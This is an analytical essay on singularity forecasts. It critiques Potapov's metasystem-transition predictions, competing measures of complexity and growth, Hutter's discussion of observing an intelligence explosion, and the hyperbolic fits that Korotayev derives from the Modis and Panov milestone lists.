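Whether a few decades are enough depends on the doubling time. A logistic curve, the standard S-shaped curve, reaches its inflection point at half its limit, so less than one doubling remains after that. Suppose the inflection point is 30 years away. If complexity doubles every 2 years on the early part of the curve, where the limit has almost no effect, it will be about 16,000 times greater at the inflection point than now. If the early doubling time is 20 years, it will be less than twice as great.

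Potapov saw no sign in 2018 that growth had begun to slow, and concluded that the inflection point was still ahead. But the absence of a visible slowdown is weak evidence that it is decades ahead. When a logistic curve has reached a tenth of its limit, its growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, which would be hard to notice in historical data. The inflection point is then only a little more than three of the early doubling times away. Some fields may already have passed theirs. Sandberg cites an analysis by D. J. LePoire that puts the midpoint of progress in physics in 1925.

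A slowdown may also be limited to one level of control. Potapov thinks S-shaped curves repeat on many time scales, so one level could flatten out while another begins to grow. An observer who sees growth slowing would have to work out whether one level is maturing or the whole series is ending.

The Essential Singularity also needs a threshold, because "far more complex" could mean ten times or a billion times. Potapov compares future systems with present ones in one passage and with "a single human without tools" in another. Potapov allows that people using modern technology may already count as a superintelligence in a loose sense, so the second comparison might put the Essential Singularity in the past.

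The Essential Singularity is vague, but unlike the basic definition, it requires a large increase in complexity before the patterns cease, which would exclude an early collapse. The basic definition requires only that the patterns cease, so a war that destroys industrial civilisation would be a singularity, and so would a long period of stagnation. Potapov sets catastrophes aside when discussing the inflection point, but nothing in the basic definition excludes them.

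The patterns may also end well before the date of the True Singularity. Bellina and colleagues conclude that the singularity date their models give is practically unrelated to any slowdown, because the models leave out external limits.

### Doubling in less than half a year

Potapov predicts that a metasystem transition will most likely take place "within a certain time range", after which the complexity of the new metasystem will double in less than half a year and exceed that of existing control systems within a few decades.

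A quantity that doubles every half year grows fourfold in one year and about a millionfold (2²⁰) in ten. Potapov infers that the new system's hardware cannot be limited to biological components.

The last part of the prediction is puzzling. A metasystem includes the systems it controls, and Potapov expects the next one to be based on human culture, so it should be more complex than human culture from the start, without needing decades to catch up. The prediction makes more sense if it concerns only the new controller. That controller could begin very simple, since 30 years of doubling every half year would make it about a billion billion times more complex.

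Potapov does not explain the figure of half a year, which does not follow from the two regularities without a value for the rise in the growth rate. Hanson shows how such a derivation could work. Before the hunting mode, the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. The doubling time fell by factors of roughly 150 from brains to hunting, 250 from hunting to farming, and 140 from farming to industry. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a next doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

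Half a year is more than ten times as long as that. An economy that doubled every five months would meet Potapov's numerical threshold but would not fit the pattern of hundredfold increases in Hanson's data. Potapov's growth figure is therefore conservative if growth rates rise as they did between Hanson's modes, but it may be too high otherwise, because a millionfold increase in a decade is extreme by any historical standard.

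### What would refute the prediction

Potapov offers this prediction to show that the concept can meet the philosopher Karl Popper's criterion that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. A deadline passing without a transition would count against it, as would a new metasystem whose complexity takes longer than half a year to double.

The prediction must be more specific before observations can count for or against it. Unless the time range has dates, a critic can never show that the transition is late. Supporters may also count too many developments as transitions. Potapov treats the Internet as a metasystem with respect to computers, and mentions the argument that control of cultures is already happening as people and artificial agents interact online. If such cases count, almost any period will contain a transition.

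The growth rate raises a different problem, because it depends on what people measure. Recent AI data illustrate this, although none of the figures below measures control complexity. The computing and spending figures come from *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Agentic inference capacity is the capacity of the world's AI chips to run AI agents.

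| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Under half a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic inference capacity, 2026 analysis | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months | Yes |
| Computing capacity, same analysis | 2.6-fold | 8.7 months | No |
| New AI computing capacity added each quarter, 2023 | About 6-fold | 4.6 months | Yes |
| New AI computing capacity added each quarter, since 2024 | About 2.5-fold | 9 months | No |
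| Spending on coding agents by OpenAI researchers, 2026 | Not stated | About 1 month | Yes |

The first two rows describe nearly the same stock of chips over the same year, yet only one passes the test. The next two rows show that a measure can pass for a while and then fail. Epoch AI attributes the fast growth in 2023 to a surge in demand after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Spending by one company's researchers can double every month while it is small, but at that rate it would soon exceed the company's whole budget.

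Measures of what AI can do have similar problems. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. This length doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, which is just too slow to meet Potapov's threshold. METR notes that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks the test includes.

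A testable version of Potapov's idea would name the system, the measure, a deadline and a minimum duration in advance. For example, somebody might predict that by 2040 a new system will direct whole organisations, and that the number of organisations it controls will grow fourfold every year for five years, or about a thousandfold in total. If the number grew only a hundredfold, the prediction would be wrong. This would test only one interpretation of the idea, and a defender could still propose another.

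### Counting parts instead of levels

Potapov describes the two regularities as "quite well grounded in the empirical data". As evidence, Potapov offers the exponential growth of neuron counts in animals and transistor counts in computers, with transistor counts doubling much faster.

These numbers support exponential growth between transitions. They do not support the claim that the time between transitions gets shorter, because neither series contains the date of a transition. They also cannot establish that growth rates rise geometrically, because it takes at least three growth rates to check whether the ratio between successive rates stays the same.

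The number of parts is an imperfect substitute for control. According to Turchin's law, the parts under a controller multiply once the controller exists, so rapid multiplication may be a sign that a transition has happened. But parts can also multiply without a transition. A thousand identical, unconnected computers in a warehouse have a thousand times as many transistors as one computer, but no additional level of control. A controller can also arise over a single existing system and add a level with hardly any new parts.

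The lists of key events do contain dates, but many of the events are not transitions. One list that Bellina and colleagues analysed has 27 entries, including the origin of the Milky Way, the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs and the fall of Rome, none of which created a new level of control. Turchin's main sequence, from movement to culture, has only six transitions. Even if the listed events are accelerating, levels of control may not be arriving faster. With Turchin's own dates for transitions in production, the intervals shrink steadily only if metalworking is dated from iron instead of bronze.

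### Whether the singularity is an event

Potapov concludes in *Technological Singularity* that it is "useless to argue about whether Singularity as a specific event will occur", or when, because the answer depends on the definition and on which scenario unfolds. Potapov describes the singularity, strictly speaking, as a virtual point where the simplest extrapolation reaches infinity, and considers the acceleration of universal evolution to be the real phenomenon.

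This conflicts with the definition earlier in the paper. The end of a pattern is a specific event, and people can usefully argue about whether it has happened. Suppose the waits between transitions have been 50, 25 and 12.5 years, so the next is due after 6.25 years. If 20 years pass without one, the series has stopped accelerating. Observers could recognise the break only afterwards, but could date it to within a few years if they agreed on what counts as a transition.

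The paper is more consistent if we read it as a claim about acceleration and take "singularity" only as a name for the point where a simple model fails. Potapov argues that all scientific models are approximate and that nobody should reject this one merely because its infinity is unreal. That is a good answer to critics who object only to the infinity, but it doesn't address the objection that acceleration is unproven for levels of control. Answering that objection would require a dated list of transitions and a measure of how complex the systems became after each one.

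## Ways to measure growth in complexity

Potapov's forecast that complexity will double in less than half a year requires a numerical measure of complexity. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* notes that fields such as data compression have their own definitions of complexity, but that no general definition exists for interacting systems. The main candidates are levels of nesting, numbers of parts, stored information, energy flow and the rate at which entropy rises. For Potapov's purpose, a measure should rise when one system gains control over others, not merely when something gets bigger.

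### Levels of nesting

*Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* traces life's nested structure from genes upwards. Genomes contain genes, cells contain genomes, bodies contain cells, and insect colonies contain bodies. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight "major transitions" in evolution, which changed how life stores and passes on information. In many of them, things that used to reproduce independently came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole.

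Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, shortened the list to seven: protocells, cells with a genetic code, eukaryotic cells (which have a nucleus), plastids (which carry out photosynthesis in plants), multicellular organisms, animal societies with non-breeding castes, and human societies with language. Some biologists accept only transitions that produce a new kind of individual. The standard examples in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* are the eukaryotic cell, the multicellular organism and the insect-style society. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, language does not meet this criterion because people who talk to each other do not merge into a higher-level individual.

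A simple score is the number of transitions in a system's history:

| System | Szathmáry's seven transitions | The three stricter ones |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 2 | 0 |
| Oak tree | 5 | 2 |
| Honeybee colony | 5 | 3 |
| Human society | 5 | 2 |

Of the candidates, nesting comes closest to tracking control. Szathmáry requires the higher level to constrain evolution at the lower one, as a body does when it stops its cells from competing. The list also covers mergers of unlike things, which Turchin's definition leaves out. But the score leaves out everything that happens within a level, including the evolution of brains and the history of technology, so an oak can score as high as a human society. It is also too coarse for Potapov's forecast, since a society that scores five would have to go through five more transitions to double its complexity.

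A rising complexity score does not prove that anything drives complexity upwards. Life began near the minimum complexity that a living thing can have, so it had room to become more complex but not less. Random changes in both directions would therefore raise the average. Szathmáry treats this as the explanation that any other must improve on.

### Parts and stored information

Counting parts gives a much finer measure of complexity than counting levels, but it ties the measure to a particular technology. Chaisson (2012) recounts in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* that the UNIVAC computer of the 1950s had about 5,200 vacuum tubes, while the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s used transistors. If complexity were measured in tubes, it would be zero for the Cray-1, and if it were measured in transistors, it would be zero for brains and for all machines built before the transistor.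 Adding neurons and transistors together would require a conversion rate between them, which nobody has established.

*Information in the Biosphere* (Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp, 2016) compares the information in computers and living things using a common unit, the byte. Each position in a DNA sequence holds one of four nucleotides, so one byte can record four positions. A human genome has 6.2 billion nucleotides and fits into about 1.6 billion bytes. One genome for each of the 7.2 billion people then alive comes to about 10¹⁹ bytes. The world's digital storage in 2014 was about 5 × 10²¹ bytes, some 500 times as much, and it had been doubling about every 2.5 years.

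Storing the information in the DNA of every cell on Earth would take about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes. Gillings and colleagues estimate that digital storage will reach this amount in about 110 years, assuming it grows by 38 per cent a year, the top of their range. At 30 per cent, the bottom of the range, it would take about 135 years.

These totals measure size. The DNA figure includes every copy of the same genome in every cell of a body, and the digital figure grows whenever somebody copies a film. The largest known plant genome has more than 40 times as many nucleotides as the human one, but few people would call the plant 40 times as complex. Stored information also controls nothing until something acts on it. Gillings and colleagues make a similar point when they compare running a program to expressing a gene. A backup in a vault may contain as many bytes as the software that runs a power station.

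### Energy flow per unit of mass

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson prefers energy because it is easier to define and measure. Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, takes the energy that flows through a system each second and divides it by the system's mass. Without the division, any star would far outrank any living thing. An adult who eats 2,700 kilocalories a day uses energy at a rate of about 130 watts, and dividing by a body mass of 70 kilograms gives just under 2 watts per kilogram. Chaisson's other figures, converted to the same unit, include the following:

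| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| The Sun | 0.0002 |
| Plants, on average | 0.09 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Laptop computer | 28 |
| Human society | 50 |
| F-35 fighter jet | 8,200 |

Energy flow per unit mass is a technology-neutral measure of complexity, and it shows acceleration. Chaisson's estimates rise from 3 watts per kilogram for hunter-gatherers 300,000 years ago to 10 for early farmers, 50 for early industrial societies and 200 for the most developed countries today. The average doubling time fell from about 170,000 years to about 4,000 and then to about 100. *What can we learn from a master plot of energy rate* (van Duin, 2024) reports that Robert Aunger used Chaisson's data to divide the history of the universe into periods. This approach uses a measured quantity to mark the start of a period, so historians need not agree on which events were important.

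It is unclear whether this quantity measures complexity. By Chaisson's figures, a fighter jet is about 550 times as complex as a human brain. Chaisson replies that jets contain computers and many other devices, that they operate in three dimensions, and that complexity is not the same as intelligence. This reply doesn't explain every odd result. Playing the violin takes 5 watts per kilogram and cutting down trees takes 8, so cutting down trees would be the more complex task. A massive star near the end of its life reaches 0.4 watts per kilogram, more than four times Chaisson's average for plants. A machine that does the same work with less energy also gets a lower score.

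Energy flow is a particularly poor guide to control. Van Duin finds that when small systems combine into larger ones, energy flow per kilogram typically falls. The Intel 4004, an early processor chip, used about 6,000 watts per kilogram, far more than any complete computer on Chaisson's list. A new level of control over existing systems could therefore appear as a loss of complexity by this measure.

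The result also depends on what one counts as part of the system. Chaisson's figure for human society includes only the mass of the people. Van Duin adds buildings, roads and machines, because much of society's energy flows through them. Their mass has grown faster than energy use, so society's score has been falling on van Duin's version of the measure.

### A brain, a data centre and a state

The measures clearly disagree when we apply them to the same three systems. The state is a rich one with 50 million people, and its storage is their share of the world's total in 2014. The data centre's storage figure, 10²⁴ bytes, is the capacity of planned facilities that Gillings and colleagues mention. Its energy figure is that of a laptop and excludes the mass of the building.

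| Measure | Human brain | Data centre | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szathmáry's transitions | 4 (for the whole person) | 0 | 5 |
| Stored information, in bytes | 10¹² | 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Energy flow, in watts per kilogram | 15 | 28 | 200 (people only) |

Each row ranks the systems differently. The data centre comes last for nesting, first for storage and second for energy flow. The state is 35 million times as complex as the brain by storage, but only 13 times by energy flow. If the state's mass includes buildings and roads that weigh 1,000 times as much as its people, its energy figure drops to 0.2, and the brain is then 75 times as complex as the state by this measure.

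None of these numbers would change if the data centre stopped storing old photographs and began to run the state's tax system, with the same machines working equally hard, even though this would greatly change what controls what. A direct measure of control would compare the states a system could be in with those its controller allows. If a controller reduces eight equally likely possibilities to one, the selection amounts to three bits, because 2³ = 8. This measure works for a thermostat or a set of railway signals, but hardly for a whole society, because nobody can list all the states a society could be in.

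### Complexity as the rate at which entropy rises

The physicist Theodore Modis proposed a measure that behaves quite differently. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, defines entropy as information content, so a messy room has more of it than a tidy one because it takes longer to describe. Complexity is the system's capacity to take in information at a given time. Modis illustrates the difference with cream in coffee. Before anyone stirs, the cup is easy to describe, with cream on top and coffee below. It is easy to describe again once everything has mixed. The swirls in between are the hard part, and that is also when entropy rises fastest. Modis therefore equates complexity, C, with the rate of change of entropy, S:

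C = dS/dt

Modis then assumes that S follows a logistic curve with an upper limit K. Its rate of change is

C = rS(1 − S/K)

where r is the early growth rate. If K is 100, complexity is 9r when S is 10, 25r when S is 50, and 9r again when S is 90. It has to peak halfway and then fall. Historical data can affect the date of the peak but not whether there is one, and Modis accepts that the peak is "a direct consequence" of choosing this curve. The argument therefore cannot count as evidence against a runaway, since it excludes one from the start. The formula C = dS/dt would allow a runaway by itself, because if S grew exponentially, C would too.

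The case for an upper limit is weak. Entropy approaches a maximum in a closed system, which exchanges nothing with its surroundings. But the Earth takes in sunlight and gives off heat, and Modis describes the world of human and natural history as an open system.

Defining complexity as a rate also has odd consequences. A library that adds 1,000 equally informative books a year would be equally complex whether it held ten thousand books or ten million, and it would have no complexity if it stopped adding books. In practice, Modis estimates complexity from the gaps between major historical events, with shorter gaps giving higher values, so his estimates measure the pace of change rather than control.

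### How the measure decides the forecast

Chaisson also finds that growth often follows an S-shaped curve, but objects to colleagues who infer that complexity will decline. People who agree on all the data can still make conflicting forecasts if they define complexity differently. Complexity defined as the height of the curve levels off and stays high, while complexity defined as the slope, as Modis proposes, falls back towards zero.

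The measures that have been rising also differ greatly in how fast they grow. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* estimates that computing power grew by a factor of 50 million in 50 years, and the figure for computing power below is based on that estimate. The third row is based on Chaisson's figures for computers, from the ENIAC of the 1940s to a laptop.

| Measure | Approximate doubling time |
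|---|---|
| Computing power | 2 years |
| Stored digital information | 2.5 years |
| Energy flow per kilogram of computer | 30 years |
| Energy flow per kilogram of people, most developed societies | 100 years |

None of these meets Potapov's threshold of half a year. The first and third rows describe the same technology over much the same period. Computers became millions of times more powerful while their energy flow per kilogram rose only about fourfold, and the laptop scores slightly below the Cray-1.

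Some measures also leave little room for the decades of rapid growth that Potapov expects. Van Duin finds that stable systems do not exceed about 100,000 watts per kilogram, and that systems above this limit, such as bombs and supernovae, are explosive. Chaisson's figure for human society is 50 watts per kilogram, which would reach the limit in five and a half years if it doubled every half year. Information could grow for much longer. Sandberg gives a physical limit of about 10⁴³ bits for a system of one kilogram and one metre. The world's digital storage in 2014 would have to double 68 times to reach even this limit, which would take 34 years at Potapov's pace.

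### Whether anyone would see intelligence explode

Definitions that rely on superintelligence also need a measure. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources increase rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which minds become far more intelligent than people. Hutter imagines a society of software minds whose computers keep getting faster, and asks what its members and the people outside it would observe.

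Suppose extra computing power speeds up simulated minds and their virtual surroundings equally. The minds notice no change in those surroundings, but the outside world seems to slow down. If their speed grows hyperbolically, they experience infinite time while only a finite time passes outside. This happens in Solomonoff's model, where each doubling of speed takes two years of the AIs' own time. The minds need not become more intelligent for this to happen.

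The outsiders see the society speed up until they can't follow it. For a while they can record events and replay them in slow motion, but eventually their equipment is too slow. Even a complete record might be useless, because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. If the society keeps turning more matter into computers, the outsiders will certainly notice, since they will be competing with it for resources, but they still won't be able to tell how intelligent it is.

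If the computing power instead speeds up only the minds, they have more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, though perhaps only up to a point. If it creates more minds of the same kind, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society as a whole might, but Hutter sees no clear link between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

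Hutter asks in what sense an intelligence explosion has happened if neither insiders nor outsiders experience one. Under an objective definition, experience does not decide the question. Outsiders could time the insiders' computations with their own clocks and set problems whose answers are easy to check. For example, anyone with a computer can check two large factors of a number by multiplying them, even if no person could have found them. Outsiders could use such tests to detect growing ability without understanding it. The tests would work only for problems with checkable answers, and only while the insiders were willing to reply.

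A test also needs a scale, and the choice of scale can create a singularity. Hutter supposes that a perfect chess player has an intelligence of 1 and that programs get steadily closer to it. The score can never exceed 1, so there is no explosion. But if we replace each score I with 1/(1 − I), then 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100 and 0.999 becomes 1,000. The new score goes to infinity as the programs approach perfect play, even though they play the same games and both scales rank all players in the same order.

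Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program that improves from 0.998 to 0.999 has become only slightly better. Any measure that only ranks systems can be rescaled in the same way. If we know only that each new system is more complex than the last, we can number them so that growth looks linear, exponential or hyperbolic. A singularity date therefore requires units that mean something on their own. Bytes and watts are such units, but they are poor guides to control. Levels of nesting track control better but give little more than a ranking.

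Outside chess, Hutter favours a general measure that defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It averages an agent's expected performance over all environments, giving simpler ones more weight. The score lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot be infinite. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but it is uncomputable, so no real computer can match it. Progress near the top could still matter, because a tiny advantage might decide which agent survives or gains power, much as a fraction of a second can decide a race. Hutter doubts that people are already close to the top, but cannot rule it out.

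## Dating the singularity from lists of milestones

Measures of complexity disagree partly because they use different units. A list of milestones avoids this problem because it needs only dates. If the gaps between milestones shrink in a regular pattern, anyone can extend the pattern to the date when the gaps would reach zero. But it is hard to tell whether the pattern comes from history or from the way people compile such lists.

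### Two lists

Theodore Modis published a list of 28 milestones in 2002, running from the Big Bang to the Internet. Ray Kurzweil used it in *The Singularity Is Near* but left out the Big Bang, so his version has 27 entries. At almost the same time, the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list of 20 "phase transitions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. Neither Modis nor Panov knew of the other's work. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, analysed both lists with the same method. The table shows about half of Modis's entries next to their nearest equivalents in Panov's list.

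| Modis's list | Date | Panov's list | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | Origin of life | 4 billion years ago |
| Cambrian explosion, first land plants | 430 million years ago | Cambrian explosion | 590–510 million years ago |
| Asteroid impact, first primates | 55 million years ago | End of the dinosaurs | 66 million years ago |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million years ago | First stone tools | 2–1.6 million years ago |
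| Control of fire | 325,000 years ago | Fire, *Homo erectus* | 700,000–600,000 years ago |
| Agriculture | 11,000 years ago | Agriculture | 12,000–9,000 years ago |
| Wheel, writing, first empires | 2900 BC | Cities and states | 4000–3000 BC |
| Greek democracy, Buddha | 440 BC | Empires, new thinkers such as Socrates and Buddha | 800–500 BC |
| Fall of Rome, the zero | 560 | Start of the Middle Ages | 400–630 |
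| Printing, discovery of the New World | 1461 | Printing, first manufactories | 1450–1550 |
| Steam engine, political revolutions | 1775 | Steam and electricity | 1830–1840 |
| Modern physics, radio, cars, aeroplanes | 1900 | None | |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | Information revolution | 1950 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | End of the communist bloc, global information networks | 1991 |

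Most of Modis's entries are clusters of events, and their dates are averages. This is why the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs appears more than 10 million years too late.

The evidence behind this list is weaker than its later use suggests. Kurzweil presented 15 lists of key events as independent, and Potapov inferred from them that the waits between transitions shrink. Fourteen of the lists came from Modis's research. Modis (2006) explained in *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, that two of these were not independent. One had come without dates, so Modis added them, and the other consisted of his own guesses. The remaining twelve lists heavily influenced both. One source was a biology professor's class assignment posted on the Internet. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was the average of 13 of the others, so it was bound to agree with them.

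### From gaps to a date

Kurzweil's charts plotted the time from each milestone to the next. Panov took the inverse of this gap to get a rate in milestones per year. In Modis's list, for example, 125 years separate the industrial revolution (1775) from modern physics (1900), so the rate after 1775 is 1/125 of a milestone per year, or 0.8 per century.

Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, a later version of the analysis, then looked for the singularity date that allowed a simple curve to fit these rates best. The curve has the form

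y = C / (t* − t)ᵝ

where y is the rate after an event in year t, t* is the singularity date, and C and β are constants. The best value of β was 1.003 for Modis's list and 1.01 for Panov's. Both are so close to 1 that Korotayev dropped the exponent, which leaves two ordinary hyperbolas:

- Modis's list: y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)
- Panov's list: y = 1.886 / (2027 − t)

Both fits have an R² of about 0.999, meaning that each curve accounts for about 99.9% of the variation in the data.

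In 1829, 200 years before the singularity date, the first formula gives about one milestone per century. In AD 29 it gives one per thousand years, and two billion years ago one per billion years. The rate also satisfies Ord's growth equation with r equal to 2. Korotayev shows that a hyperbola describes this pattern much better than the exponential Kurzweil had claimed, and that Kurzweil's book contains a drawing of a hyperbola a few pages after the chart.

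### The milestones due after 1995

The formula also predicts individual milestones. Since the rate is 1 divided by the gap, turning the formula upside down gives

next gap = (2029 − t) / 2.054

Each gap therefore uses up about 49 per cent of the time that remains. Modis's last milestone was in 1995, when 34 years remained.

| After the milestone in | Years left until 2029 | Next gap in years | Next milestone |
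|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 34 | 16.6 | Mid-2011 to early 2012 |
| 2011.6 | 17.4 | 8.5 | Early 2020 |
| 2020.1 | 9.0 | 4.4 | Mid-2024 |
| 2024.4 | 4.6 | 2.2 | Mid-2026 |
| 2026.6 | 2.4 | 1.1 | Late 2027 |

Panov's list gives similar dates. After 1991, the curve puts further milestones near 2010, 2019, 2023, 2025 and 2026.

The curve would fit infinitely many milestones before 2029, but nearly all of them would fall at the very end. The 14th milestone after 1995 would come about a day before the curve ends. If the curve failed only on that last day, there would have been 14 milestones in 34 years, which is a lot but still finite.

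Modis tested a different version of the runaway trend, in which each milestone adds about twice as much complexity as the one before. Because Modis calculates complexity from the gaps between milestones, each gap is about half as long as the previous one. In the paper on entropy, Modis calculated that this trend would have produced new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, converging on a singularity in about 2021. Modis calls the trend exponential because complexity grows by a constant factor per milestone, but in calendar time it too runs away at a finite date.

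Modis found that none of the five milestones had occurred. There had been many smaller advances, but nothing comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. An S-shaped curve fitted to the same data put the next two milestones around 2033 and 2078. In an earlier update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis had reached the same conclusion about the first three dates and suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

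The two runaway curves, exponential and hyperbolic, are easy to confuse, but they make very different predictions, so refuting one does not refute the other. Modis (2013), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, wrote that the exponential pattern required more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century. Korotayev's hyperbola for Modis's list predicts none in 2025, and his hyperbola for Panov's list predicts only one.

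### Who decides whether AI counts

The entropy paper, which concluded that nothing had happened, first appeared in a journal in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Modis has since revised that conclusion in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which counts AI as a milestone, dates it to 2023 and ranks it with the Internet. Modis now expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052.

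To compile the list for this study, Modis emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences, but only a few contributed. The 128 events came mainly from four sources: Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a list by the biochemist Paul Boyer, a list that Modis drew up with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and 25 events that ChatGPT supplied and Modis edited. Four scientists, including two laureates, then reviewed the list and each suggested one or two additions. Modis made the final decision about AI and dated it by when its effects began to be felt, not by any invention.

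AI in 2023 arrived ten years before the date from Modis's S-shaped curve and eleven years after the date from Korotayev's hyperbola. Even if everyone accepts it as a milestone, it therefore doesn't favour either curve over the other.

People can also disagree about how many milestones AI represents. A defender of the hyperbola could count neural networks' success at recognising images in 2012, the prediction of protein structures in 2020, and models that reason step by step in 2024. These match the first three dates in the table. But Modis's milestone for 1900 combines physics, radio, electricity, cars and aeroplanes. By that standard, all the AI of the past fifteen years is one milestone, and at least two of the milestones the hyperbola predicted have not happened. Dividing recent history more finely than older history makes change appear to accelerate.

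A forecast date also leaves open what the event will be. Modis noted that Boyer's list included two undated future milestones: people devastate other species and the environment, and then disappear. Modis matched these to 2033 and 2078, but offered a more cheerful alternative for the same years, with a cluster of technical achievements followed by teleportation or the creation of life.

### Why a near-perfect fit is easy to get

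Suppose that somebody in the year 2000 writes down one event from 1,000 years ago, one from 500 years ago, one from 250 and so on. Each gap is half the age of the event that begins it. If the event's age is a, the gap is a/2 and the rate is 2/a. The age is 2000 − t, so

y = 2 / (2000 − t)

This is a perfect hyperbola with a singularity date of 2000, whatever the events were. More generally, if every gap is the same fraction f of the event's age, then

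y = (1/f) / (present − t)

and the singularity date is simply the year in which somebody made the list.

Modis's list is close to this case. Of its 26 gaps, 25 are between 34 and 75 per cent of the earlier event's age in 2000, and the average is about half. The last gap, from 1950 to 1995, is 90 per cent. Korotayev's constant of 2.054 corresponds to a fraction of 49 per cent.

Human memory could produce exactly this spacing. Schmidhuber suggests in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that people and societies may give equal memory to intervals that double in length going back in time. The period between two and four lifetimes ago would then get as much memory as the period between four and eight. If each interval supplies one milestone, the milestones form the list in the example above, with a constant of 2. Korotayev's constants, 2.054 and 1.886, lie on either side of 2.

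Schmidhuber found a pattern of milestones converging on 2040, but later doubted it. His list starts with modern humans leaving Africa some 41,000 years before that date. Each later milestone comes after about half of the remaining time has passed, with an error of not much more than 10 per cent. He warned readers that he was born in 1963 and would very much like to see the convergence, which might have led him to notice the patterns that fit and ignore others.

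Modis's method of choosing milestones may add to the effect. In the 2025 study, Modis sorted events into time bins that get geometrically longer further back, and took the peaks as milestones. Two events 40 years apart can be separate milestones if they are recent, but will normally share a bin if they happened 5,000 years ago. Longer bins suit such a long history, but they also favour gaps between milestones that grow in proportion to their age.

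The high R² does not help to separate these explanations. The gaps in Modis's list range from 45 years to 6 billion, and Korotayev's fit uses their logarithms, so large errors barely lower R². The curve is typically wrong by 15 to 20 per cent, and sometimes by much more. For example, it predicts a gap of 102 million years after the first mammals, while the list gives 71 million. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) raised the same objection to Kurzweil's charts, noting that doubling or halving a value barely moves a point when both axes are logarithmic. Modis likewise rejected R² as proof that Kurzweil had chosen the right curve.

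### How few gaps determine the date

When a singularity date is fitted to milestones spanning billions of years of evolution, it depends almost entirely on the milestones of the last few centuries. Moving the date from 2000 to 2029 lengthens the time between the invention of agriculture and the singularity by 0.3 per cent, but lengthens the time between the 1950 milestone and the singularity by 58 per cent.

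We can see how uncertain the date is by keeping the constant 2.054 and calculating the singularity date that would make each recent gap fit exactly. For example, the gap after 1775 was 125 years, and 125 × 2.054 is 257 years, which puts the singularity in 2032.

| Milestone | Years to the next one | Singularity date from this gap alone |
|---|---|---|
| 440 BC | 997 | 1611 |
| 560 | 901 | 2411 |
| 1461 | 314 | 2106 |
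| 1775 | 125 | 2032 |
| 1900 | 50 | 2003 |
| 1950 | 45 | 2042 |
| 1995 | 28, if AI in 2023 is next | 2053 |

The gaps between the older milestones are too long to date anything to within a century. The gaps after 1775, 1900 and 1950 give dates for the singularity that differ by up to 39 years. The best overall fit may well be 2029, but the data cannot justify so precise a date. Adding AI as the next milestone would push that date later.

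Another problem with Kurzweil's charts is that they measure time backwards from the present. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the journalist Kevin Drum noticed that one chart stopped about 30 years before Kurzweil's book came out. He extended the line to the present and found that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. If the gap after each event is about half the event's age, an invention two weeks old must have had a successor a week ago.

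Kevin Kelly generalised the point in his Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, arguing that any chart of this type has its singularity at time zero, which is always now. In a version of the argument in Veneer Magazine, Benjamin Franklin draws the same chart in the 1700s and finds the singularity in his own day. When Kelly reposted the essay 20 years later, he still regarded the singularity as an illusion that would always seem about to happen.

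In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because a straight line can be extended only if the time axis is linear. He had told Washington Monthly that the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. This is a fair defence of the chart, but it means he cannot use the milestones to date the singularity.

Kelly's criticism largely doesn't apply to Korotayev's method, which treats the singularity date as unknown and estimates it from the data. If Franklin had used this method on the early part of Modis's list, the estimated date would not necessarily have fallen in his own century. But Franklin would have had to make his own list of events that seemed important in the 1700s, and many of them would probably have been recent.

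A real forecast from 1909 gives mixed evidence. *Making AI Inevitable* recounts that the historian Henry Adams extended the "Law of Acceleration" that year to human thought, which he said would progress along "a straight line to infinity". According to Korotayev, one version of Adams's calculation gave 1921 and another gave 2025. The earlier date was only 12 years after Adams wrote, as Kelly would expect, but the later one is close to Korotayev's own date.

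### Whether two independent lists settle the matter

Korotayev shared many of these doubts. He objected to how Modis and Panov chose, described and dated their events, and began to take the lists seriously only when both produced almost the same equation. Neither Modis nor Panov had tried to fit such a curve.

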